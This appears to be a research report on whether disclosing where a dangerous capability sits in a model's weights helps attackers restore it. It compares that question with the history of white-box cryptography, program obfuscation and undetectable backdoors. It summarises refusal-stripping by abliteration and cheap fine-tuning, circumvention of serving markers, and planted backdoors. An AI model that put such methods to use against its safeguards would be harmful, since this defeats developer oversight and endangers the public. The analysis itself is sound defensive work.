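# Does knowing where a capability sits in an AI model help attackers restore it?

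## What does it mean for a capability to sit at a known place in a model?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Almost everything it can do comes from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers would rather not give everyone access to some of its abilities. The knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, and the ability to find security flaws in a company's software is as useful to a thief as to the people who fix them. So developers hold dangerous capabilities back, and lately some researchers have trained models to concentrate a dangerous capability in one part of the weights, where they can delete it. Either way, someone may learn where in the model the capability sits, or used to sit.

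Whether knowing where a capability sits helps an attacker who has the model's weights depends a good deal on what "where" means, since it can refer to at least four different things. "Capability" is easier to define. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) defines it informally as the ability to perform a particular type of task. Answering questions about viruses is one capability, and writing working programs in a given language is another.

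### Inside the file

A model is a large file of numbers plus a fairly short set of instructions for using them. The basic unit of these instructions is the neuron, which multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. If the inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights are 0.5 and −1, the sum is −2, and a function that turns negative numbers into zero makes the output 0. If the second weight were 1 instead, the output would be 4. Nobody could tell from either weight alone what the neuron is for. Thousands of neurons make up a layer, and each layer's output feeds the next. The last layer produces a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one).

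Many large models also divide their layers into groups of neurons called experts and use only a few experts for each token. The model card for K3, a model from Moonshot AI's Kimi brand in China, lists 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers, with 896 experts, of which 16 are active for a given token. Only 104 billion weights, under 4 percent of the total, are used at a time. A small learned component called a router picks the experts for each token. Nobody assigns the experts subjects, so despite the name, an expert need not specialize in a field such as virology or programming. Each expert's weights have an exact location in the model's file, but no label there describes what the expert does.

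A place is any identifiable part of the model, such as a layer, an expert, or a handful of neurons. It can also be a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons in a layer that grows stronger or weaker as a whole. The place is known once somebody has worked out what it does. Researchers use "localization" for both finding such a place in a finished model and creating one through training.

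Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a much smaller set of examples, adjusting the same weights. Developers use it to teach the model refusal, which means declining harmful requests. Refusal training changes the model's responses but does little to the knowledge stored in it. According to *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a research post by the AI company Anthropic, refusal training and the filters around a model leave that knowledge unchanged.

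Unlearning is more ambitious, since it alters a finished model so that it loses, or at least appears to lose, chosen knowledge. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) edited a model with 8 billion weights until its success at writing Perl programs had fallen by more than half, with little damage to its other skills. When they then fine-tuned it on eight examples, it regained at least half of what it had lost in all five runs. Eight examples are far too few to teach Perl, so most of the skill must still have been in the model.

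A suppressed capability remains in the model's weights but does not show in normal use, while a removed one has to be learned again. Data filtering is the cleanest way to get a model without the capability, because the dangerous material is left out of the training text and the model never learns it. To tell suppression from removal, Roland and colleagues fine-tune every model they compare on the same small sample (512 passages, or about half a million tokens, in their main experiments) and measure how much ability comes back. A large, quick return suggests that the capability was suppressed.

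The test limits the attacker's resources, and its result holds only within that limit. Roland and colleagues describe theirs as a model of a limited adversary, and they expect partial recovery even from filtered models once an attacker uses substantially more resources. Proud and Fram point out that an attacker with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch, so no change to the weights makes recovery impossible. A capability is therefore "removed" when restoring it takes roughly the same resources as teaching it to a model that never had it.

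### How an attacker comes to hold the weights

Most people use AI models through a website or a programming interface, without access to the weights. According to *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on the terrorist misuse of AI, this lets the developer update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who is using it and for what. An attacker who has a copy of the weights avoids all of this control and monitoring. Security researchers call such a person a white-box attacker, meaning someone who can inspect and alter every part of the system.

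The simplest way to become one is to download the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the file for anyone to run and change, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026. A user who runs the model can trivially switch off filters that screen questions and answers, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The developer also cannot take the file back. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company shipped an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, that turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and it went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which was drawing over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote.

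The other way to get a model's weights is to steal them. This would give an attacker direct access to what RAND, an American research organisation that has studied how to protect weights, calls the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of RAND's study by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and covers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, developers keep weights mostly in data centres but sometimes still on researchers' own hardware.

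A developer can remove part of a model before publishing it and keep the complete version on its own servers. People who download the public file then get the reduced model, while someone who steals from the servers may get the complete one.

### Four kinds of known place

A *suppressed capability* is one that a model has but does not normally show. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a way to suppress dangerous knowledge deliberately. Its method trains a model to give hazardous answers only when a special marker controlled by the serving software is present, and to refuse otherwise. The knowledge stays in the weights by design, and the paper acknowledges the risk that someone could get around the marker. If a researcher worked out which layers supply the hazardous answers, those layers would be the capability's place in the model.

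An attacker may not need to know where a capability sits, because the obstacle is the model's refusal to use it. Safeguards sit in a different place, which an attacker can find without knowing where the virology or chemistry is. Refusal is the standard example. Proud and Fram note, citing earlier work, that an attacker can strip it from an open model with one edit to a single direction, a practice called abliteration. *Guardrails Under Test* put harmful requests to 27 models, including two whose safety training had been deliberately removed, and those two complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. Disabling their refusal did not require locating any knowledge about weapons.

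An *emptied place* is a known location from which the developer has removed the capability. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents a method that steers chosen knowledge into reserved weights during training. One training run then yields two models, a knowledgeable one before the developer deletes those weights and a safer one after. Anyone who downloads the safer model and reads the documentation knows exactly where the missing knowledge used to be, but there is nothing left there to recover. So far, the evidence that the place is really empty comes from measuring how well small models, with 64 million and 254 million weights, predict text on the subject. The models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous capability, and the paper calls its results a proof of concept.

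A developer might prefer to keep the reserved part and switch it on for some customers. Roland and colleagues built a model of 800 million weights with four *removable modules* of 49.2 million weights each. The modules cover virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Unlike the experts in Kimi K3, these modules have labels, because the subject of each training text determines which module learns from it (a technique called gradient routing). A vetted biosecurity laboratory could have the virology module on while everyone else has it off, and switching the four modules on or off separately gives 16 versions of the model. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied the method to any of its production models. But any complete copy of a model built this way would contain the capability, intact and labelled.

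The last two cases can involve the same location. A published diagram might show the virology module in the same position in every layer. It would show someone with the public download where the module was removed, and someone with the stolen original where it still is. Judging whether the diagram is safe to publish therefore requires knowing which file the attacker has.

### What publication saves an attacker

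We can compare these situations by how much effort each step takes. This method of comparison is the report's own, and its numbers are invented. Let S be the effort needed to find the place, E the effort needed to restore the capability once the place is known, and R the effort needed to restore it by a method that doesn't require knowing the place, such as ordinary fine-tuning on examples. "Restoring" means bringing the capability back to whatever level the attacker needs. If the known place is that of a safeguard, S is the effort needed to find the safeguard and E the effort needed to disable it.

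An attacker who has not been told the place can search for it and then use it, at a cost of S + E, or can ignore it and pay R. A sensible attacker takes whichever is cheaper. Once the place is public the search costs nothing, and the choice is between E and R. Publication therefore saves the attacker

min(S + E, R) − min(E, R),

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts in the brackets.

| Situation | S | E | R | Cost if the place is secret | Cost if it is public | Saving |
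|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed and easily retrained | 40 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Removed | 40 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Still present in a module, costly to relearn | 40 | 1 | 500 | 41 | 1 | 40 |

With the suppressed capability, the attacker doesn't search, because that route takes 41 units of effort and fine-tuning takes 5. Publishing the place opens a route that takes only 1, so secrecy was adding very little protection. Such a low R is realistic for refusal, at least. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a case in which less than $200 of fine-tuning on a single graphics card cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion weights to roughly 1 percent. The saving of 4 units can still matter, since an attacker limited to 3 fails while the place is secret and succeeds once it is public.

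The attacker has to teach the model the removed capability again whether or not they know where it used to sit, so E equals R and publishing the location saves nothing. This assumes that the old location gives no head start, for example by being an easier place to put the knowledge back. Experiments have to check that assumption. If retraining there took 480 units and retraining elsewhere took 500, publishing the location would save 20.

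Knowing the location makes a large difference here because the capability is still in the file, as a module that can be switched on. Relearning the capability would take the attacker 500 units of effort. Finding the module and switching it on takes 41 while its location is secret, and 40 of those go to the search. The defence therefore relies almost entirely on an undisclosed design, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle, the old rule that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. But even here, leaving the module in the file helps the attacker more than publishing its location does. The first reduces the effort by 459 units, from 500 to 41, and the second by another 40.

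By the formula, the saving can never exceed S, because publication spares an attacker only the search, or the gap between R and E. It is large only when the place is hard to find and the route through it takes much less work than the way around. Most of the disagreement about publishing is about how large S and that gap are for a given model and defence.

This formula leaves out several things that matter in practice, including skill. The search may take a specialist a few weeks, while most people could neither do it themselves nor afford to have it done, and a single price for S hides that difference. Publishing where a capability sits can turn a research problem into something a reader looks up, but the formula would count only the specialist's few weeks. Sometimes skill hardly matters because someone else has already done the work. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, stripped versions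 of open models circulate on the same public repositories as the originals and are just as easy to download. They may work less well than the originals, and the largest are far too big for a home computer, but using one requires no knowledge of where anything sits.

Price also leaves out the risk of being caught, which can differ greatly between two routes that cost the same. The developer of a closed service can watch for misuse and shut the attacker's account. Open-weight models, as Casper and colleagues stress, generally have no central monitoring, so an attacker working on private hardware can make repeated attempts unobserved. Someone who steals a model's weights runs most of the risk during the theft. But if an attacker has to rent computers for a long search, knowing where the capability sits could shorten the period in which someone might notice, which would help even if the rental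 bill is small.

The formula covers a single attacker working alone, but attackers can share what they find. Suppose a hundred people want the capability in the module. If each has to search separately, publishing its place saves them 4,000 units in total. If the first to find the place posts it online, the others can skip the search, and official publication saves the group only 40. The first finder can also post the altered model itself, which spares the others E as well. People already share models this way. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. The more freely attackers share, the less a developer gains by keeping the place secret, because once one attacker finds it, the others can learn it too.

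## What happened when secret keys were hidden inside published code?

Cryptographers have spent more than twenty years on a closely related problem, in which a company gives its customers a program containing a secret key and wants to stop them from extracting it. The key is a short string of bits that controls encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A television box, for example, must contain the key that unscrambles the channels its owner pays for, and the owner has the best reason to look for it.

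Ordinary encryption software can't protect a key hidden in published code, because its designers assumed that the people at both ends could trust their own computers and had to worry only about somebody listening in between. In *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation*, Chow, Eisen and colleagues (2002) instead assumed a white-box attacker, who can read and change anything while the program runs. A standard program has no defence against such an attacker, because a debugger, a common tool for inspecting running software, will show the key while the program uses it. They called the attempt to protect keys from this attacker "white-box cryptography".

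A customer who controls a box that runs the program can go on using it without knowing the key. Chow and colleagues accepted this and thought the damage from it would be fairly small. They feared that a customer would extract the key and post it online, because then nobody would need a box. A key for AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, can be as short as 128 bits, which would fit in a text message.

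### Merging the key into tables

Their solution was to build the key's effects into tables instead of storing the key separately. Suppose one step of a toy cipher takes a single digit, adds a secret digit, 3, and drops any tens. The table for that step turns 0 into 3, 1 into 4, and 9 into 2. The program can look up each answer without the key, but anyone who opens the table can read the key from the entry for 0.

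So the company relabels the table's outputs at random, for example writing 8 in place of 3 and 1 in place of 4. It builds the reverse relabelling into the next table, so the program still gets the right result. Somebody who sees only the first table learns nothing about the key, because each of the ten possible keys could have produced that table under some relabelling.

In symbols, let T and R be two consecutive steps of the cipher, and let F, G and H be random relabellings, which cryptographers call encodings. The program stores

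T′ = G ∘ T ∘ F⁻¹ and R′ = H ∘ R ∘ G⁻¹,

where ∘ means that the step on the right comes first and ⁻¹ marks a reversal. Running the two tables in order gives

R′ ∘ T′ = H ∘ R ∘ G⁻¹ ∘ G ∘ T ∘ F⁻¹ = H ∘ (R ∘ T) ∘ F⁻¹.

G has cancelled out, and it appears nowhere in the file by itself.

The safest version would be a single table listing the encrypted form of every possible input. It would have no inner steps to study, but for AES it would need about 5.4 × 10³⁹ bytes. Chow and colleagues approximated it with a network of small tables totalling 770,048 bytes. That was still 177 times the size of the tables in an ordinary AES program, and each encryption took 3,104 lookups, compared with about 300 operations in the ordinary program. To keep the network even that small, they had to apply most of the random relabellings to only four bits at a time.

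They thought it safe to conjecture that no perfect long-term defence against such an attacker exists, and aimed only for a useful degree of protection for a limited period. Companies could replace the program regularly. They could also randomise each customer's copy differently, so that a ready-made attack on one copy would be less likely to work on another.

### The published design breaks

The AES design was broken after two years. At the same workshop series in 2004, a team from France Télécom presented an attack that recovers the entire key in fewer than 2³⁰ steps (about a billion), whereas trying every key would take up to 2¹²⁸. In *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation*, Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi (2005) acknowledged that they could learn nothing obvious from any single table. But the tables have to fit together for the program to work, and the team could undo the relabelling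 by studying how groups of tables behaved in combination. They programmed the main steps of the attack and confirmed that these worked.

A later design, proposed in 2009 to resist this attack, was broken in 2012 in about 2³² steps. Other researchers reduced the work needed to break the original design to 2²² steps, around four million. Bos, Hubain and colleagues list these and several other successful attacks in *Design de cryptographie white-box*. According to *Exploiting Linearity in White-Box AES*, every white-box version of AES in the scientific literature has eventually been broken.

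All of these designs were public, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle, which comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs's writing on military ciphers in the 1880s. Everybody who uses a system shares its design, so the design is likely to leak, and replacing it is slow and expensive. Only a few people hold a key, and they can change it quickly. It therefore makes sense to let all the security rest on the key and to invite experts to attack everything else. This principle is harder to apply to white-box cryptography, because the attacker also has the key in disguised form, protected only by the random relabellings.

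Companies that sold white-box products instead stopped disclosing their designs. Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Cryptography*, say that vendors ignore Kerckhoffs's principle by keeping the details secret, and change the design once somebody breaks it. The secrecy made attacks harder because the published attacks required knowing which tables carried out which step of the cipher and what kind of relabelling protected them. A customer with only the finished program had to work that out by hand, which took a specialist a good deal of time. Much of the products' commercial value came from how much work this took. A developer who declined to say which part of a model holds its virology knowledge would be withholding similar information.

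### An attack that needed no map

In 2016 Joppe Bos, Charles Hubain, Wil Michiels and Philippe Teuwen showed that an attacker could often recover a hidden key without knowing where it was in the code. Their method, which they called differential computation analysis, was adapted from an attack on hardware. Engineers had known since the late 1990s that a chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it is handling, and that statistics can recover a key from enough measurements. When software runs on the attacker's own computer, the attacker can record exactly what it reads from and writes to memory, without the noise present in power measurements.

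The attack works on the key one byte at a time. A 128-bit AES key has 16 bytes, each with 256 possible values, so testing each byte separately requires at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. Because AES is public, anyone can take an input and a guess at one byte and calculate what a particular bit inside the cipher would be if the guess were right. The attacker sorts the recorded runs into two groups by that predicted bit and checks whether the records in the two groups differ on average.

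Suppose, with invented numbers, that some recorded bit matches the true inner bit 60 percent of the time despite the relabelling. If the guess is right, the recorded bit will average about 0.6 in one pile and 0.4 in the other, a difference of 0.2. A wrong guess sorts the runs roughly at random, so both piles average about 0.5. With 400 runs, the difference between two random piles will usually be below 0.1, so the right guess stands out. The attacker doesn't need to know which table produced the bit or how the designer disguised it.

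Good relabelling should bring that 60 percent down to 50. Alpirez Bock and colleagues showed that it often doesn't, largely because each relabelling covers only four bits. They proved that relabellings this small leave a recognisable pattern when the guess is correct. Larger ones would hide more, but the tables grow very quickly. Combining two four-bit values takes a table of 128 bytes, while combining two eight-bit values takes 65,536 bytes.

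One program on the team's list, a challenge based on DES (an older cipher than AES), was published in 2007 and went unsolved for five years, until two people solved it independently. The new method extracted its key from 65 recorded runs in less than an hour, including the download. *White-Box Cryptography*, a conference talk (Bos, 2017), reports that 16 runs were enough for two other programs, neither of which used relabelling. A more elaborate AES design from 2013 took 2,000 runs at first and 500 later. The 2019 paper added a second automated attack, in which the attacker deliberately causes errors in the calculation and learns from the wrong answers.

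The method needs either the real inputs or the real outputs of the cipher, so it fails if the program receives scrambled data, returns data scrambled in a different way, and relies on another machine to undo both scramblings. The team met one challenge program of roughly this kind, and the secret kept outside the file gave them more trouble than anything hidden inside it. They eventually got the key with a different, mathematical attack, after a painful stretch of taking the program apart by hand.

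Nobody knows how well the method works on commercial products. Bos and Michiels, both at the chip maker NXP, wrote that they had extracted the key from every publicly available white-box program but had not investigated any commercial ones because, as far as they knew, no company had offered one for testing.

The attack's effect on the value of secrecy can be described using the same three efforts as before: the search (S), using what it finds (E) and the way around (R). Before 2016, someone facing an unfamiliar white-box program could either spend weeks on skilled analysis (S) followed by a short calculation (E), or try up to 2¹²⁸ keys (R). Publishing the design would have saved the attacker all of S. Differential computation analysis reduced R to about an hour for the programs it worked on, so even a perfectly kept design secret could delay an attacker by at most about an hour. Attackers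 no longer needed to understand the designs, which were as hard to understand as before.

### What the contests measured

Companies kept their designs secret, so researchers set up WhibOx, a series of contests that began in 2017, to test secret designs in public. The organisers said that some firms had turned to home-made solutions that depended on secrecy because it was so hard to build anything scientifically sound. The *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017), a WhibOx contest, asked designers to submit the source code of a working AES program with a key of their choice hidden in it. They could stay anonymous and did not have to explain anything. Attackers could download each program as soon as it was posted, and won by submitting its key.

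| Contest | What the program did | Entries | Broken by the close | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES encryption | 94 | 94 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES encryption | 27 | 24 | 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA signatures | 97 | 97 | 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA signatures | 47 | 47 | almost 5 days |

Most programs were broken much sooner than the record holders. In 2017, 81 of the 94 programs fell within a day, and the runner-up lasted 12 days. (Slides from WhibOx (2019) credit the 2017 winner with 29 days, but its score of 406 points corresponds to 28 under the contest's formula.) Three programs were unbroken when the 2019 contest closed, but this was limited evidence of progress because WhibOx (2019) gave attackers only 20 days after the submission deadline, and many designers had entered at the last moment. All three were broken 51 days after publication. *Defeating State-of-the-Art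 White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks* (Goubin, Rivain and Wang, 2020) then demonstrated a faster statistical attack on the three winning programs from 2019.

Programs have survived for less time since then, but the task also changed, so this does not show that attackers improved. Designers now had to hide keys for ECDSA, a method for signing messages digitally, and had almost no published work on doing so to build on. Most entries were each broken by several teams. The WhibOx (2021) scoreboard lists one team that broke 92 of the 97 programs. The winning attackers in the 2024 contest, team "kerckhoffs", were mostly from Germany's federal office for information security. They broke 46 of 47 programs, and the WhibOx (2024) rules barred them from attacking their own entry.

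These figures are the best available measure of how much protection a secret design gives, since every entry used one. They are rough, though, and may understate or overstate that protection. Programs had to be fairly small and fast (in 2019, at most 20 megabytes and one second per run), and contestants handed over source code without the extra layers that protect a commercial product, both of which favoured the attackers. But attackers earned more points for a program that had survived longer, so a team that had already found a key had some reason to delay submitting it, despite the risk that a rival would submit it first. Attackers were also competing for only points and a few hundred dollars, whereas the key to a payment system would attract people with more at stake.

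Some researchers have since turned to designing new ciphers instead of hiding a key inside AES. These ciphers use deliberately huge tables that can't be compressed and that serve as the key. Anyone who copies all the tables can do everything the owner can, but it is hard to move that much data off a phone unnoticed. Chakraborti, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) propose one such cipher in *EWEMrl* and emphasise its longevity. In *On the Fault Injection Security of White-box Ciphers*, Alam, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) study how ciphers of this family cope with deliberately caused errors, so this older line of attack remains a concern. No published white-box design for a standard cipher has yet stood up to attack. Theorists have also studied whether anything can be provably hidden from someone who holds the whole program.

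### Failure as a foundation, value as a delay

The title of the French version of the 2016 paper ends by saying that Kerckhoffs wins in the end, and it is hard to disagree on the main point. Keeping a weak design secret did not make it strong, and it prevented outsiders from measuring the weakness, so customers had little to rely on except the vendor's word. A general attack later worked on programs whose designers had never described them to anyone.

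Vendors could reply that they never promised permanent protection. ECRYPT, a European network of cryptography researchers, grants that an attacker who knows a home-made design may well be able to break it, but says that keeping the design secret can make it hard to break in practice. It concludes that industry is "forced to achieve security through obscurity for now". Products also have protections beyond the hidden key. According to Bos, they add further disguises around the encryption code, check that it is running on the right device, and include a mechanism for frequent updates.

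Regular updates protect a hidden key if each new key arrives before attackers extract the old one. A company whose product was as good as the 2017 winner would stay ahead of attackers indefinitely if it issued new keys every two weeks. With a product like most of the other entries, it would have to change keys every day. The secret must also lose its value quickly. Alpirez Bock and colleagues give the example of a live football match, for which a key extracted the next morning is worth very little. They add that even this can be hard to manage when devices connect to the internet only occasionally.

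Hiding keys in published code did delay attackers, but the delay varied enormously between designers, and nobody could tell in advance whether a design would last a month or an afternoon. The method suited companies that could replace their keys and did not need any one key for long. Are language model developers in the same position?

### How far a key resembles a capability

A dangerous capability most resembles a hidden key when it remains in the weights at an undisclosed place. As with a white-box program, the attacker has the whole file, and the developer hopes that finding the right part will take too long. But a capability differs from a key in some ways that help the developer and others that help the attacker.

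A key is a random number, so once it is gone from a file, no amount of study or training will bring it back. A model can relearn an ability that has been removed, as Perl's quick return in Proud and Fram's edited model showed. For about a decade, white-box vendors faced attackers who had no easy way to extract a key without first working out where it was hidden, and the arrival of one in 2016 was a shock. Developers of open-weight models never had such a period, because fine-tuning was an ordinary tool from the start and can restore an ability without anyone knowing where it sits.

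A key is also either right or wrong, while a capability can be partly restored. In the contests, a server could confirm a break as soon as somebody submitted the right 128 bits, and a key with a single wrong bit decrypts nothing. An attacker might get what they need from a model that has recovered only half of its former skill, in which case the developer's protection fails sooner than a vendor's would. But the attacker may also have trouble knowing whether the capability has recovered enough. They can test a model's ability to write Perl by running the programs, but if they want advice on pathogens and lack the training to judge it, they might be unable to tell a restored ability from fluent nonsense.

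The 2016 attack does not carry over directly to language models. It depended on the public AES standard, which let attackers calculate what the program should compute at each step for any guessed key. No comparable standard specifies the number that should appear in layer 40 when a model answers a question about viruses, and the answer probably draws on many parts of the network at once. Attackers would need other ways of searching, and developers might try to mislead them with decoys. This could make S larger for a model than it was for a cipher, but the history of hidden keys is a reason not to assume so. The early design was broken in two years, even though each of its tables was unreadable by itself.

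For a developer, the most useful difference between a secret key and a model's capability is that the capability can be left out. A television box shows a blank screen without its key, so the vendor has to give customers the key, but a language model can still write letters and fix code without detailed knowledge of virology. White-box cryptography researchers spent two decades looking for a good way to hide something they could not remove. Most developers face that problem only if they want to keep the capability for some users.

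Those who do keep it lose the advantages that made delay worthwhile for vendors. They cannot recall the weights, whose contents may stay useful for years, unlike a key to Saturday's match. A few weeks' delay could help with knowledge of software flaws, which goes stale as companies fix them, but would change little for knowledge of how a disease spreads, which stays useful.

Developers also cannot easily vary their copies. Chow and colleagues wanted to scramble the program differently for each customer, so that an attacker who broke one copy would have to start again on the next. An open-weight release is normally a single file, identical for everyone who downloads it, so a capability located in one copy is in the same place in all the others.

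## Can anything be provably hidden from someone who holds the whole program?

White-box designers scrambled their programs and hoped nobody would untangle them. Theorists have looked for a way to rewrite any program so that it does the same job but provably hides how it works. They call this program obfuscation. If it worked well enough, a developer could obfuscate a language model, publish it and say openly that a suppressed capability was somewhere inside.

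The most ambitious version is black-box obfuscation. A black box is something people can use but not open, such as a model behind a website. By this standard, someone who holds the obfuscated program should learn nothing from it that they could not also learn by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper from 2001, turned this into a condition on probabilities. Let O(P) be the obfuscated form of a program P, and let A be any efficient attacker who reads O(P) and answers a yes-or-no question about P. There must then be an efficient S, limited to querying P, that answers "yes" almost equally often:

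|Pr[A(O(P)) = yes] − Pr[S(queries to P) = yes]| ≤ ε,

where ε shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the program's length. A single yes-or-no question is a mild test. Barak and colleagues chose it because they wanted to prove that no obfuscator can pass even this test for every program.

### Two programs that give away a secret

The proof starts with two random strings, a and b, each of, say, 128 bits. Program C returns b if its input is a, and zeros for any other input. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on a, and returns 1 if the result is b and 0 otherwise.

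Someone who can only query these programs will almost certainly see nothing but zeros. C returns zeros unless they guess a, and D returns 0 unless they submit a program that already gives b for a. After a trillion queries, their chance of having guessed either string is still below 1 in 10²⁶.

Somebody who holds the code can give C to D as input without understanding either program, and D returns 1. Scrambling the code doesn't prevent this, because the scrambled programs must still do what the originals did.

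Suppose someone replaces C with a dummy that returns zeros for every input. D then returns 0, so the person with the code notices the swap, while the person limited to queries almost certainly can't. The code therefore reveals one bit of information that the queries did not, which is enough for the proof.

Barak and colleagues joined C and D into a single program with a switch that selects which one runs. An attacker sets the switch each way to recover the two halves, then runs D on the scrambled C. Circuits need extra work because a circuit accepts only inputs of a fixed length, and the scrambled C may be too long for D. Barak and colleagues solved this with a version of D that lets the attacker work through C gate by gate on encrypted bits.

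The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time or the obfuscated program sometimes gives a wrong answer. If a problem such as factoring large numbers is hard, it also holds for networks with a fixed number of layers whose gates only add up their inputs and compare the total with a threshold. These networks are simple relatives of neural networks.

But Barak and colleagues acknowledge that their programs are contrived. They proved that no obfuscation method works for every program, but one might still work for a particular useful program. Some programs are trivial to obfuscate because queries already reveal everything about them. For example, ten queries reveal every output of a program that adds 3 to a digit, so its code has nothing left to hide. Nobody has shown whether a language model with a suppressed capability can be obfuscated. The theorem rules out a general guarantee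 of protection for developers, but it doesn't guarantee that an attacker will succeed.

### A weaker guarantee and its price

Barak and colleagues also defined a more modest goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, usually shortened to iO. Take two programs of the same size that give the same output for every input, such as one that computes 2(x + 3) and one that computes 2x + 6. After obfuscation, no efficient attacker should be able to tell which of the two they have been given:

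|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ ε.

One obfuscator of this kind, too slow to be practical, goes through all programs of the right size in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function. Both originals then give the same result. That result might be readable, so iO doesn't guarantee that a program becomes unintelligible. But Barak and colleagues proved that an efficient iO method would hide differences between programs about as well as any obfuscator can.

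Suppose a model file contains a module that no input ever activates. The model then behaves exactly like one whose module contains only zeros, so after iO nobody could efficiently recover anything from the module, or even tell that it was there. Deleting the module would achieve the same. If some input, such as a secret marker, does activate the module, the two models behave differently on that input, and the definition of iO does not directly guarantee that the module stays hidden.

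For years every proposal for building iO relied on a mathematical assumption made up for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of these. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) replaced them with four that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons. Two concern linear equations with errors added, one with small errors throughout and the other with large errors in a few places. The third concerns special algebraic groups, and the fourth is that a very simple type of random-number generator exists, in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. If all four hold in a strong form, iO exists for every circuit whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of the security setting.

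That settled whether iO is possible in principle, as long as attackers have only ordinary computers. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) point out in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* that the constructions from well-founded assumptions are insecure against quantum computers. Researchers are trying to build replacements from lattices, mathematical grids that underlie much of the newer cryptography. According to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), all of these candidates rely on non-standard assumptions, many of which have already been broken.

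The computation required is further from practical than the theory. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, a 2026 paper that reviews the history, describes an early line of constructions that turned a circuit of size s into one of roughly s^10.92, later improved to s⁵. Even at s⁵, 1,000 gates become about 10¹⁵. More recent work brings the growth close to proportional when a short proof shows that the two programs are equivalent, but growth rates leave out the fixed overhead of making the scheme secure. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls the running time "literally galactic" in *Obfuscation* (2026). He puts the overhead above the tenth power of the security parameter, which is usually set at 100 or 120. At 100, that is more than 10²⁰.

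The largest recent speedup comes from Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, revised in June 2026. They estimate that one slow step now runs at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster than before. This sounds more decisive than it is, because the step had been extremely slow. It now takes a negligible share of the total time, and another step dominates. They still begin their summary by saying that iO remains far from practical. The scheme also depends on a new assumption. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, judges it infeasible today, though perhaps only a few improvements away from a handful of uses.

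Early implementations of obfuscation are far from handling an AI model. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, notes from a podcast about the Ethereum Foundation's team, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. Such a circuit has only 16 possible inputs, so a 16-row table could hold the entire function. The team's 2026 roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, sets a target of 64 bits or more and lists the project as 10 percent complete. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for a single token, and each multiplication takes dozens of logic gates, so a circuit for one token would have trillions of gates.

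An approach called local mixing needs less computation but has no proof of security. It adds junk gates to a circuit, shuffles them, and repeatedly swaps small groups of gates for others that do the same thing. Its designers hope to make it secure through rounds of attack and repair, as the designers of hash functions (which turn data into short fingerprints) did over about three decades, and to use AI to speed up those rounds. In *Obfuscation (Part III)*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) calls this a risky bet that follows "a graveyard of failed attempts at white-box cryptography".

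### Backdoors that an inspector cannot find

Cryptographers have had more success at hiding something specific inside a neural network. In this work the roles are reversed, since the attacker hides something and the defender searches the weights. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well in tests, but the company keeps a backdoor key. With that key, the company can reverse the model's decision on any application x by changing a few minor details to get x′. If h is the delivered model and its two possible answers are 1 and −1, then h(x′) = −h(x).

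How well the backdoor is hidden depends on what the bank can inspect. If the bank can only query the model, the company can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any model. The altered details act as a signature that only the key's owner can produce. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can find even one input for which the backdoored model and the original differ.

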